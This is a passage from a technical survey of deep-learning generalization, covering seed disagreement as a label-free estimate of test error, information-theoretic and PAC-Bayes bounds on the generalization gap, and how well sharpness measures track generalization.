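In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) studied why networks share mistakes. They looked for patterns, or features, in the last internal layer of 20 CIFAR-10 networks and matched them between networks. Pairs with many features in common consistently shared a large part of their mistakes, while pairs with few varied much more in how many they shared. Even the pairs with the least overlap shared around 35% of their mistakes, far more than chance would produce with ten classes. Disagreement can equal the test error only if the networks share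 some mistakes, but if they share too many, it falls below the test error.

### The theorem needs the labels it is meant to replace

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the theorem comes close to restating its own assumption. They point out that the average disagreement equals what they call the predicted error, which is the error rate the networks would have if the true labels were random draws from their votes. Calibration requires the real labels to behave like such draws at every level of vote share. The equality requires this only on average over all levels, so their proof that it follows from calibration takes just a few lines.

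Their version also shows that the theorem applies equally to a single network that outputs calibrated probabilities, as Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues remark too. If we draw two random answers from those probabilities for each input, the rate at which the answers differ equals the error rate of a randomly drawn answer.

A more practical objection is that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels for it, and anyone who has those labels can measure the test error directly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the critique. They accept that having to check calibration would defeat the method's purpose of avoiding labeling, but suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data.

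Kirsch and Gal tested how stable calibration is. They trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds shrunken photographs from ImageNet. They began with the images on which the networks disagreed least, then gradually added images with more disagreement and recalculated the calibration error at each step.

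The calibration error grew with disagreement on both test sets and was markedly worse on CINIC-10. Calibration therefore got worse in the cases where an estimate of the test error would be most useful. The same trend appeared on ImageNet and in a test across different styles of image, using groups of networks with five different designs.

The difference between test error and disagreement leveled off while the calibration error kept growing, and the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement. A shortage of images with high disagreement can't explain this, since on CINIC-10 each step added about 10,000 images to the first 50,000. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the regularity is real but that the proposed calibration measures do not explain it.

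Their logical objection is hard to answer, because no label-free check can rule out shared mistakes. The theorem still helps explain the results. It reduces the question of why disagreement between two networks matches the test error to the question of why the votes of many seeds are calibrated. It also implies that disagreement will be lower than the test error when those votes are overconfident, but a user can't tell from the theorem whether they are.

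### Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Nakkiran and Bansal had warned that the match gets worse on inputs unlike the training data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues tested this with PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. They trained 50-layer networks on one style and tested them on all four, using five pairs of networks for each training style. Some networks started from random weights, and others from weights already trained on ImageNet. The table gives some of the results.

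| Training style → test style | Pretrained: test error | Pretrained: disagreement | From scratch: test error | From scratch: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo → photo | 2.5% | 3.2% | 22.8% | 18.7% |
| Art → photo | 5.1% | 5.9% | 44.4% | 31.6% |
| Cartoon → art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 69.1% | 41.9% |
| Cartoon → sketch | 26.7% | 24.0% | 60.8% | 50.7% |
| Photo → cartoon | 67.2% | 21.0% | 72.9% | 44.3% |
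| Photo → sketch | 71.8% | 25.0% | 78.2% | 23.9% |

Some of the matches are close. Pretrained networks that had learned from cartoons misclassified about a quarter of the art images and disagreed on about a quarter of them. For pretrained networks, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues count only three clear failures among the 16 combinations of styles: photo to cartoon, photo to sketch and sketch to photo. This count is generous, since they treat sketch to art, with a test error of 52% and a disagreement of 41%, as an approximate match.

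Among the pretrained networks, disagreement was at most 1.7 percentage points above the test error but as much as 47 points below it. In that worst case, where networks trained on photos were tested on sketches, the two networks in a typical pair must have given the same wrong answer to at least 47% of the sketches.

Disagreement did not even rank these results correctly. It was lower for photo to cartoon than for cartoon to art, although photo to cartoon had more than two and a half times the test error.

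Pretraining often brought disagreement closer to the test error. This is also surprising, because the two pretrained networks in a pair started from identical weights except in the last layer, which could have led them to make the same mistakes and rarely disagree.

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023), which studies how disagreement on familiar data relates to disagreement on shifted data, points out that disagreement by definition does not depend on how labels relate to inputs. If the correct labels for some images change while the images remain the same, the test error can change a great deal while the disagreement stays the same.

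Other label-free estimates are also less accurate on unfamiliar data. Kirsch and Gal describe a method by Garg and colleagues that uses labeled examples of the original kind to set a confidence threshold, so that the share of those examples below it equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new inputs below the threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data. This method did better than disagreement in Garg and colleagues' comparisons, but it also got worse as the new data moved further from the original data.

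### Where the balance might come from

The equality has another form in terms of bias and variance, which *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) uses to derive it again. Write each vote as a list with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other class. The variance is the average squared distance between a network's vote and the average vote of all seeds. The squared bias is the squared distance between that average vote and the correct label, averaged over inputs. Then

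Disagreement = variance

Test error = (squared bias + variance) / 2

Disagreement and test error are equal exactly when squared bias equals variance, meaning that the systematic part of the networks' errors is as large as the part that changes from seed to seed. In the example with q = 0.8, squared bias and variance are both 0.32. But the paper assumes calibration to derive that disagreement equals test error, so it doesn't explain why squared bias and variance would be equal.

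Jiang, Baek and Kolter offer an explanation that starts from features rather than calibration. In their CIFAR-10 networks, a few features were common, and more networks learned these than the long tail of rare ones. The networks tended to all classify images with few features correctly, while the images they disagreed on tended to have more features, many of them rare.

Jiang, Baek and Kolter built a simplified two-class model from these observations. Some images contain a few common features, and the others contain a larger number of rare ones. Each network can learn only a limited number of features, mostly common ones. It classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise it guesses. Two networks that have learned some of the same features tend to make the same guess. From these rules, they derived exact formulas for accuracy and agreement.

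In simulations, accuracy and agreement stayed close across a wide range of network capacities and mixtures of images. They diverged when only the number of rare features changed, but were close again when the numbers of common and rare features changed in proportion. In this model, the equality therefore depends on how features are distributed in the data. The model also makes some convenient assumptions, including, in the main simulations, that networks with any features in common make the same guess 90% of the time.

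After working out the theory, they tested two predictions of the model. The first was that merging classes should leave the difference between test error and disagreement about the same, because merging doesn't change the images. When they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five, disagreement was 4 to 5 percentage points below the test error, compared with 5 points for the original classes.

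The second prediction was that changing the mix of images could make disagreement differ from test error. They sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were, divided them into five equal groups, and trained and tested networks within each group. Disagreement and test error now differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the middle group, for example, the test error was 41% and the disagreement 31%.

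This support for the model is modest. The difference was no larger in two of the five groups than in the full dataset, and the split left far fewer training images in each group. Smaller training sets alone probably don't explain the result, because the earlier CIFAR-10 networks trained on 10,000 images of all kinds showed a difference of only about 3 points.

By the theorem, the 10-point difference in the blue-image experiment also means a calibration error of at least 0.1. The votes were therefore poorly calibrated even though the training and test images came from the same group, the situation in which Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues had hoped to assume good calibration.

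## Why would inconsistency between seeds limit the generalization gap?

Calibration explains why disagreement would match the test error, but not why inconsistency would follow the generalization gap. A theorem by Johnson and Zhang gives a reason by setting an upper limit on the gap that falls as networks trained with the same procedure make more similar predictions. The limit also depends on a second quantity, which nobody can measure well for a deep network.

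### The theorem

The theorem concerns the expected gap, which is the gap averaged over seeds and over training sets of n examples. Two quantities limit it. One is D, the sum of inconsistency (how much predictions vary with the seed) and instability (how much the seed-averaged prediction varies with the training set). The other is I, the mutual information between the weights and the training data:

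I = average over training sets S of KL(weights trained on S ‖ weights averaged over all training sets)

The KL divergence here compares the probability distribution over weights that the seeds produce from S with the mixture of such distributions over all possible training sets. I is zero if the weights don't depend on the data, and it grows as the weights contain more information about which examples the procedure used. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

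The loss must lie between 0 and 1, and it must not react too sharply to a change in the predictions. More exactly, there must be a number γ such that replacing the predicted probabilities p with q never changes the loss by more than γ/2 times the 1-norm of p − q. Then, for every positive number λ,

Expected gap ≤ γ² × ψ(λ) × λ × D + I / (λn), where ψ(λ) = (e^λ − λ − 1) / λ²

One can pick whatever λ makes the right side smallest. A small λ shrinks the term with D and enlarges the term with I. When I is at most nγ²D, a convenient choice is λ = √(I / (nγ²D)). This λ is at most 1, so ψ(λ) is below 1 and neither term exceeds γ√(DI/n). The limit then simplifies to

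Expected gap ≤ 2γ√(DI/n)

For example, let the loss be 1 minus the probability of the true class. If that probability rises by 0.1, the other classes lose 0.1 in total, so the 1-norm of the change is at least 0.2 and γ is 1. With invented values of n = 4,000, D = 0.5 and I = 800, the limit is 2 × √(0.5 × 800 / 4,000), or about 0.63. Halving D lowers it to about 0.45. Using the best λ instead of the convenient one lowers these limits to 0.51 and 0.38.

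### Why staying close to the average prediction helps

The proof compares each network with m(x), the prediction for input x averaged over all seeds and all training sets. This average doesn't depend on any particular training set, so its expected loss is the same on training examples and new ones. A network's gap must therefore come from the differences between its predictions and m(x).

1. Subtract the loss of m(x) from the loss of network A on each example, and call the difference the excess loss. The expected gap in excess loss equals the original gap, because the part subtracted has no gap.

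2. Limit the size of the excess loss on new data. By the condition on the loss, the average squared excess loss is at most γ²/4 times the average squared 1-norm of f(A, x) − m(x). The path from f(A, x) to m(x) can go through m(S, x), the average over seeds for the network's own training set:

‖f(A, x) − m(x)‖² ≤ 2‖f(A, x) − m(S, x)‖² + 2‖m(S, x) − m(x)‖²

The squared distance to an average is never larger than the average squared distance to its members. The proof can therefore replace m(S, x) in the first term with the prediction of a sibling network, and m(x) in the second with the seed average for another training set. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared 1-norm distance between two probability lists is at most twice their KL divergence. The first term is then at most four times the inconsistency and the second at most four times the instability, so their sum is at most 4D. The average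 squared excess loss is therefore at most γ²D.

3. Account for the dependence of the weights on the data. If someone had chosen the weights without looking at the training examples, those examples would be as good as new ones. The average excess loss on them would differ from its true average only by chance, and less so when the squared excess loss is small. Trained weights do depend on the examples. The proof carries the statement over to them by adding the KL divergence between their distribution and a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the data. With the mixture over all training sets as the reference, this cost averages exactly I:

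λn × expected gap ≤ n × ψ(λ) × λ² × (average squared excess loss) + I

Dividing by λn and inserting γ²D gives the theorem.

The third step is necessary because D describes only predictions on new inputs. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that memorizes its training examples and gives the same answer to every other input. Its generalization gap can be large. If inputs never repeat, any two networks it trains make the same predictions on new data, whatever the seed or training set, so D is zero and only the quantity I can account for the gap.

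### What each term registers

| Situation | Inconsistency | Instability | I | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | Above zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| All seeds learn the same accident of the sample | Low | High | Above zero | Can be large |
| Memorized examples, constant answer elsewhere | Zero | Zero | Infinite, if inputs never repeat | Can be large |

Freshly initialized networks make different predictions because their weights differ, but none of them has seen any data. So both I and instability are zero, and the bound on the gap approaches zero as λ does. Inconsistency can therefore be high even when there is no generalization gap. Johnson and Zhang excluded networks with very high training loss from their main analysis because traces of this initial randomness probably remain early in training.

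The second row shows why the theorem includes instability. Suppose most of the cats in one training set happen to be on sofas. Every seed may learn to call an animal on a sofa a cat, so the networks agree with each other and their inconsistency is low. Another training set without this coincidence would lead to different predictions, which raises the instability. Using inconsistency alone means assuming that such coincidences matter little or that their effect rises and falls with the differences between seeds. The theorem doesn't justify this assumption, although using inconsistency alone worked in Johnson and Zhang's experiments.

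Noise in training affects the two quantities in the limit, I and D, in opposite ways. It spreads the final weights over a wider region, so they depend less on the particular sample and I falls. But it also makes the seeds' predictions differ more, which raises inconsistency. A noisier procedure can therefore have a larger D without having a larger gap. Comparing procedures by D makes sense only if I is similar or changes in the same direction, and Johnson and Zhang found that D predicts the gap best when final randomness is low for every procedure compared.

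Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, quantify the benefit of noise for an idealized kind of training. It is gradient descent in continuous time, with random noise of variance 1/β pushing the weights equally in all directions and a weak pull toward the initial distribution. At any time during training, with probability 1 − δ over the training set, the average gap in error is at most

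√((β × average initial loss + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This limit doesn't grow with training time or the number of weights. The noise keeps the distribution of the weights from moving too far from its starting point, so the KL divergence between the current and initial distributions never exceeds β times the average initial loss. Mutual information can't exceed the average divergence from a fixed distribution, so I in Johnson and Zhang's theorem has the same limit. If a ten-class network starts with a loss of 2.3 and β is 350, I is at most 805.

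The limit is useful only if β is no larger than roughly n, which requires quite a lot of noise. Harel and colleagues point out that noise can raise the training error, so a smaller gap doesn't imply a lower test error. Their experiments on small two-class problems gave guarantees that were better than guessing but not tight. The noise of ordinary stochastic gradient descent also differs from this noise, because it can be much stronger in some directions than in others.

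### What the theorem does not give

Johnson and Zhang consider I impractical to estimate for a deep network because it involves distributions over all the weights. It may also be far too large for the theorem to be useful. With n = 4,000, D = 0.5 and γ = 1, the simplified limit reaches 1, the largest possible gap for this loss, when I is only 2,000 nats, or half a nat (less than one bit) per training example.

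The problem is worst for deterministic training, which always produces the same weights from the same data. Inconsistency is then zero, but I can be infinite. Johnson and Zhang acknowledge that their limit may be useless in this case. Harutyunyan and colleagues state that I is infinite in their experiments even when the seed varies. If so, the theorem gives no finite limit for much of the training where researchers use inconsistency.

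The theorem also requires a bounded loss, while the experiments measured the gap in cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Johnson and Zhang say that a more complex analysis could remove this requirement. A common workaround is to mix a small constant into the predicted probabilities so that none can reach zero. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) does this with a constant that keeps every probability above 0.0001 in a ten-class problem, so the cross-entropy can't exceed 9.21. But the loss is still very steep near that minimum probability, so γ would be about 1,100 instead of 1 after the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

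Even when I is finite, an upper limit on the gap doesn't imply that the gap correlates with inconsistency. A procedure with a limit of 0.63 could have a gap of 0.1, while another with a limit of 0.45 has a gap of 0.3. The theorem makes a relationship plausible, but only experiments can show whether the two rise and fall together. The theorem also concerns averages over seeds and training sets, so it guarantees nothing about a single network.

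### From inconsistency to disagreement

Johnson and Zhang also prove a version with the squared 1-norm in place of the KL divergence. If D₁ is the sum of 1-norm inconsistency and 1-norm instability, then

Expected gap ≤ (γ²/2) × ψ(λ) × λ × D₁ + I / (λn)

The proof is the same except that it doesn't need Pinsker's inequality. Since D₁ is at most 2D, this limit is never higher than the original. It can be much lower when networks are confident and disagree. For the two invented late-training seeds in the earlier example, inconsistency was 1.1, while half the 1-norm inconsistency was 0.47.

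This version links disagreement indirectly to the gap. When every network assigns nearly all its probability to one answer, 1-norm inconsistency is roughly proportional to the disagreement between seeds, so lower disagreement lowers the limit on the gap, without any assumption about calibration. This link no longer holds when the networks spread their probability over several answers.

Johnson and Zhang's results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. Across all procedures with low final randomness, Kendall's tau with the gap was 0.39 for disagreement and 0.81 for inconsistency. After they removed the networks with high training loss, which tended to be less confident on new data, the values were 0.73 and 0.78.

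### Older limits based on the weights

Limits on the gap that use I are older than Johnson and Zhang's work. They rest on the idea, explained in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), that generalization suffers when the weights depend too heavily on the particular training set. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)). This limit doesn't involve D. With n = 4,000 and I = 800, it is 0.32, half of Johnson and Zhang's simplified limit for D = 0.5.

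The newer theorem improves on the older limit only if the predictions are very consistent. Since ψ(λ) is always above 1/2, the newer limit for γ = 1 is above √(2DI/n), which is at least as high as the older limit whenever D is 0.25 or more. If D were 0.05 in the same example, the best λ would give a limit of about 0.20, compared with 0.32 from the older theorem. But D was mostly above 1 in Johnson and Zhang's CIFAR-100 runs. For a loss with γ = 1, lowering D from 3 to 1 wouldn't lower the smaller of the two limits, so the newer theorem can't fully explain a correlation in that range.

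Stability bounds take another route and ask how much training depends on a single example. If replacing one training example never changes the expected loss on any input by more than ε, the expected gap is at most ε. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a standard result for convex losses, which have no separate valleys. If the loss has a slope of at most L and the steps are small enough,

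ε ≤ (2L²/n) × sum of all step sizes

With 4,000 examples, L = 1 and a step size of 0.01, this reaches 0.63 after 125,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs with batches of 64. It grows at every step even if the actual gap has stopped growing.

The training loss of a deep network is not convex, and bounds for nonconvex losses are more fragile. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) notes that they can depend sensitively on the number of steps, the step sizes and the smoothness of the loss. It analyzes the mutual information between the data and a noisy version of the weights, adding the noise only in the analysis so that training is unchanged. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) cites an earlier result that, for one accelerated form of gradient descent, the stability parameter can grow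 at least exponentially with the number of steps, even on convex problems. Johnson and Zhang's theorem has no explicit term for training length. D can fall during training, but nobody knows how I changes over the same period.

### Newer limits based on predictions

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, keep the information finite by measuring how well one can recognize the training data from the trained network. They group 2n examples into n pairs and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The conditional mutual information is how much the weights reveal about the coin flips when all the examples are known. Each flip carries at most 0.69 nats, so the total is at most 0.69n. But the weights from deterministic training often reveal every flip, and the limit on the gap is then 1.18, which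 is still useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the weights with the network's predictions. For each pair, they measure how much the two predictions reveal about the coin, and prove that

Expected gap ≤ average over pairs of √(2 × information about the coin)

Predictions contain no more information about the coins than the weights that produced them, and they are far easier to analyze. The information they contain about one coin is also linked to instability. When the other coins are known, this information is at most a quarter of the sum of two KL divergences between the distributions of predictions before and after swapping the examples in that coin's pair.

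When Harutyunyan and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap was 5% and their prediction-based limit was 16%. They also added noise to the training to compute a limit based on the weights. After one epoch, the weight-based limit was about 45%, the prediction-based limit was 10%, and the actual gap was 2%. The prediction-based limit was less accurate early in training on handwritten digits, when it was large although there was almost no gap. Computing it also requires repeated training on different halves of a labeled pool, while measuring inconsistency requires only unlabeled inputs and networks trained with different seeds.

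Later work replaced the predictions with the losses on each example, then with differences between losses, and finally with a binary version of the losses themselves. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, describe this as a sequence from the loosest limit to the tightest. For errors scored as 0 or 1, they prove an exact equality under a symmetry assumption. However, the information in that formula depends only on the training error, the test error and the share of examples used for training, so anyone who can calculate it already knows the gap. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (November 2026) still uses the limits based on predictions and losses as its standard starting point.

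Disagreement can also appear in a limit without any mutual information. Bazinet and colleagues compare the network of interest with a surrogate, a second predictor whose error they can already limit. If the network is wrong on an input, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

Test error of the network ≤ test error of the surrogate + disagreement

They measure disagreement on unlabeled data and add a margin for the finite sample. Their version for smoother losses uses the 1-norm between predicted probabilities. With 99% confidence for each guarantee, they obtained these limits on test error:

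| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Network with random weights around a learned average | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| *Actual test error of the network of interest* | *0.50%* | *5.84%* |

These limits are far tighter than one based on the size of the weights, which came to 3.8 × 10²¹ percent on CIFAR-10. The best of them is still about three times the actual error. It also relies on held-out labels, because the surrogate is tested on labeled examples left out of its training.

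Disagreement can even help a majority vote among several classifiers, because for a given average error, classifiers that make different mistakes can correct each other. *Machine Learning* (2025), a text on learning theory, gives an upper bound on the vote's error in two-class problems, using disagreement measured on unlabeled data. More disagreement reduces this bound, so the calculation needs a lower bound on disagreement.

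Using a network from another seed as the surrogate in Bazinet and colleagues' inequality wouldn't remove the need for I. The inequality would bound the difference between the two networks' test errors by their disagreement, but that difference is nearly zero after long training anyway, and both networks could still have the same large generalization gap.

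## How is sharpness measured, and how well does it track generalization?

Sharpness measures how much a network's training loss rises after a slight change to its weights. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises steeply and flat if it barely changes. Measuring sharpness requires only one trained network and its labeled training data, whereas disagreement and inconsistency require at least two networks.

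### Curvature and perturbations

Near a minimum, the loss curves upward in some directions and stays almost level in others. The Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of weights, describes this curvature. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature along all the weights.

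One can also perturb the weights and watch the loss. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss that any change of length ρ or less can cause. Average-case sharpness is the average rise after adding random noise with standard deviation ρ to every weight. At a minimum, and for small ρ, both reduce to the Hessian measures:

Worst-case rise ≈ (ρ²/2) × largest eigenvalue

Average rise ≈ (ρ²/2) × trace

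Sharpness, defined as the worst-case rise in loss, depends mostly on the slope of the loss when the network is away from a minimum. It therefore measures a different property in networks that haven't finished fitting their training data than in those that have.

The worst-case rise in loss also depends on how many examples share a perturbation. To measure m-sharpness, we draw batches of m training examples, find the worst perturbation for each batch separately, and average the resulting rises in loss. With m = 1, every example gets its own worst perturbation. Suppose one example's loss has curvature 4 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and another example's loss has the reverse. Their average loss has curvature 2 in every direction, but each example alone has a direction with curvature 4, so sharpness is twice as large with m = 1 as with m = 2. *A Modern Look at the Relationship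 between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reports that most earlier studies found that worst-case sharpness correlates better with generalization than average-case sharpness does, especially when m is small.

### Why flat minima might generalize

The test loss is a slightly different function of the weights than the training loss. Imagine the test loss as the same valley, shifted sideways by a distance s. A network at the bottom of the training valley then sits a little way up the side of the test valley, and for curvature λ

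Test loss − training loss ≈ λs²/2

For a shift of s = 0.1, the gap is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.5 if it is 100, so the same shift produces a smaller gap at a flatter minimum.

PAC-Bayes bounds make a related argument rigorous. They concern a network whose weights are random draws around the trained weights w, with noise of standard deviation σ. As in Johnson and Zhang's proof, the limit on the gap grows with the KL divergence between this distribution and one that doesn't depend on the data. If the reference distribution has the same noise but is centered on zero, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Leaving out some small terms, the gap in error is then at most

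‖w‖ / (2σ√n)

A network at a flat minimum can take more noise before its training error rises, so σ can be larger, which lowers the limit. The length of the weights affects the limit as much as the flatness does. For 50,000 examples and weights of length 50, the limit is 0.45 when σ is 0.25, but 2.2 when σ is 0.05, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### One function, many sharpnesses

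In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that a network's sharpness can change while its predictions stay the same. *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2022) summarizes the argument. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying the weights of one layer by a positive number α and dividing those of the next layer by α changes no predictions, but it can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily high.

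For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx. With a single training input x = 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum. At these minima, the Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries of 1, so its eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The table compares two of these minima, which compute the same function.

| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
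|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst loss rise for a change of length 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.50 |
| Worst loss rise when each weight changes by up to 10% | 0.022 | 0.022 |

The shifted-valley picture is flawed because rescaling changes the shift as well as the curvature. In the same example, suppose the correct test output is 1.1 instead of 1. The test loss is then ½(1 − 1.1)² = 0.005 at both minima. The curvature is 50 times higher at the sharp minimum, but the nearest point with zero test loss is only 0.01 away, compared with about 0.07 at the flat one, so the two effects cancel. Curvature alone therefore can't predict the gap unless the shift stays the same.

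The last row of the table is a form of adaptive sharpness, which measures each weight change relative to the weight's size. Multiplying a weight by α also multiplies the allowed change by α, so rescaling between layers doesn't affect the measured sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this also holds for the common kinds of rescaling in modern image networks and, approximately, in transformers.

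Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the final scores. For example, if a classifier with one weight and two classes scores the correct class 3 higher than the other, the curvature of its cross-entropy loss, measured relative to the weight, is 0.41. Doubling the weight raises the difference to 6 and lowers this curvature to 0.09 without changing the predicted class. Soudry and colleagues showed that weights can keep growing long after the training error reaches zero, so a network can become flatter in this sense while its test loss rises. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed a version that divides the scores by their standard deviation across classes.

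Dinh and colleagues' argument shows that sharp minima don't always generalize badly. But as Kaur and colleagues point out, training would be unlikely to reach the lopsided weights used in that argument, so it leaves open whether sharpness predicts the gap among ordinarily trained networks, a question that requires experiments.

### Sharpness does well in a large comparison

Keskar and colleagues found in 2016 that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse test results than training with small ones. This fits the idea that sharpness causes poor generalization, but batch size could also affect each separately.

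Jiang and colleagues compared sharpness with more than 40 other measures and variants on their 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks. Their most successful measure was a relative version of worst-case sharpness, which is based on how much the weights can change, in proportion to the size of each, before a change in the worst direction pushes training error above 10%. A network counts as sharp if a small change is enough to do this.

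The table shows Kendall's tau with the gap in error for groups of networks that differ in one hyperparameter. The last column ranks the same networks by the hyperparameter itself, according to its commonly expected effect. For example, a higher learning rate is expected to give a smaller gap.

| What varies | Relative sharpness | Sharpness bound with absolute changes | The hyperparameter itself |
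|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 0.15 | -0.36 | 0.97 |
| Learning rate | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Optimizer | 0.30 | 0.30 | -0.06 |
| Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Average of the rows above | 0.52 | 0.40 | – |
| All networks pooled | 0.48 | 0.40 | – |

The average of 0.52 is slightly higher than the 0.49 for the benchmark described earlier, which is the true gap with two points of noise added. But on the pooled networks, that benchmark scored far higher than any sharpness measure. The path norm, the best of the measures based on the size of the weights, averaged 0.31.

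Sharpness predicted the effect of dropout poorly. More dropout almost always reduced the gap, but relative sharpness barely tracked this, and absolute sharpness predicted the opposite. For learning rate and weight decay, sharpness predicted the gap about as well as the settings did. Its advantage is that a single measure works for several hyperparameters, whereas the predictions in the last column need a separate rule for each.

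Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sharpness still helps predict the gap once the hyperparameters are known. For pairs of networks, they calculated how much knowing which network is sharper helps predict which has the larger gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, given the values of up to two hyperparameters. Relative sharpness scored highest of the measures they tested, but its lowest value across choices of known hyperparameters was only 0.054. For comparison, the gap itself scored 0.050 with five points of noise added and 0.164 with two points. So the correlation doesn't come entirely from one or two hyperparameters, but the evidence that sharpness plays a causal role is weak.

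### What the averages hide

A measure can have a low average error and still fail completely in particular cases. If it perfectly predicts the effect of nine changes to training but always gets the tenth wrong, its average error is only 10%. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst case, because it can't explain generalization if it is consistently wrong about some ordinary change.

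They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. They then took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten seeds for each setting, and compared all 100 combinations. For each pair of settings, they calculated how often a measure wrongly predicted whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink. They left out pairs whose difference in gap was too small to distinguish from noise.

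Each of the 24 measures tested, including several based on flatness, was wrong for every combination of seeds in at least one pair of settings. Many failed in most of the comparisons that changed depth. A relative flatness measure based on random perturbations worked well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Almost all the settings where it failed used CIFAR-10, on which the smaller networks overfitted badly.

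In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a closely related measure had a tau of 0.90 for depth. Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that did much better than a coin flip, on average, at predicting the effect of depth on CIFAR-10. One difference between the studies is that most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while Dziugaite and colleagues' networks did not. A measure's score therefore depends on which networks the researchers train.

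Filtering out noise left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons that changed width, because the rest showed no clear difference in the generalization gap. Low scores for width can therefore partly reflect a lack of clear differences to predict.

The worst case is a harsh standard if a forecast only needs to be right most of the time. Some measures had low error in a large share of the comparisons, and the flatness measures based on PAC-Bayes bounds did well on average in both studies. But relying on such an average requires knowing that the new networks resemble the ones studied.

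### Sharpness can follow the learning rate

Kaur and colleagues looked for simple changes to training that lower the largest eigenvalue without improving generalization. They trained an 11-layer image network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly, so differences in test accuracy were close to differences in the gap between training and test error. They used batches of either 100 or 5,000 images.

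With small batches, raising the learning rate lowered the eigenvalue and improved test accuracy, as the flatness hypothesis predicts. With large batches, it still lowered the eigenvalue, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving.

The learning rate affects the largest eigenvalue because gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature is too high. In a valley with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, and every step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the largest eigenvalue is much above 2/η, and in practice the eigenvalue tends to stay near that value. This predicts an eigenvalue of about 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and about 40 for a learning rate of 0.05. Kaur and colleagues' large-batch networks ended up close to this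 prediction, so their sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate.

Sharpness and generalization also did not always improve together when other settings changed. Raising the batch size and the learning rate together lowered the eigenvalue but did not change test accuracy. Very high dropout lowered both the eigenvalue and test accuracy. Batch normalization, which standardizes the values inside a network, improved accuracy without consistently lowering the eigenvalue. These results concern only the largest eigenvalue, and Kaur and colleagues note that the trace could behave differently.

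### Larger networks and different data

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on newer networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, because comparing curvature makes most sense on the same loss surface. They found no consistent support for a correlation between sharpness and test error, or for a weaker pattern in which the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too.

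Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Among 56 of them tested on ImageNet, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative. When sharpness was measured without score normalization, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error. The networks may not all have been trained to almost zero training error, so the result is stronger evidence about test error than about the generalization gap.

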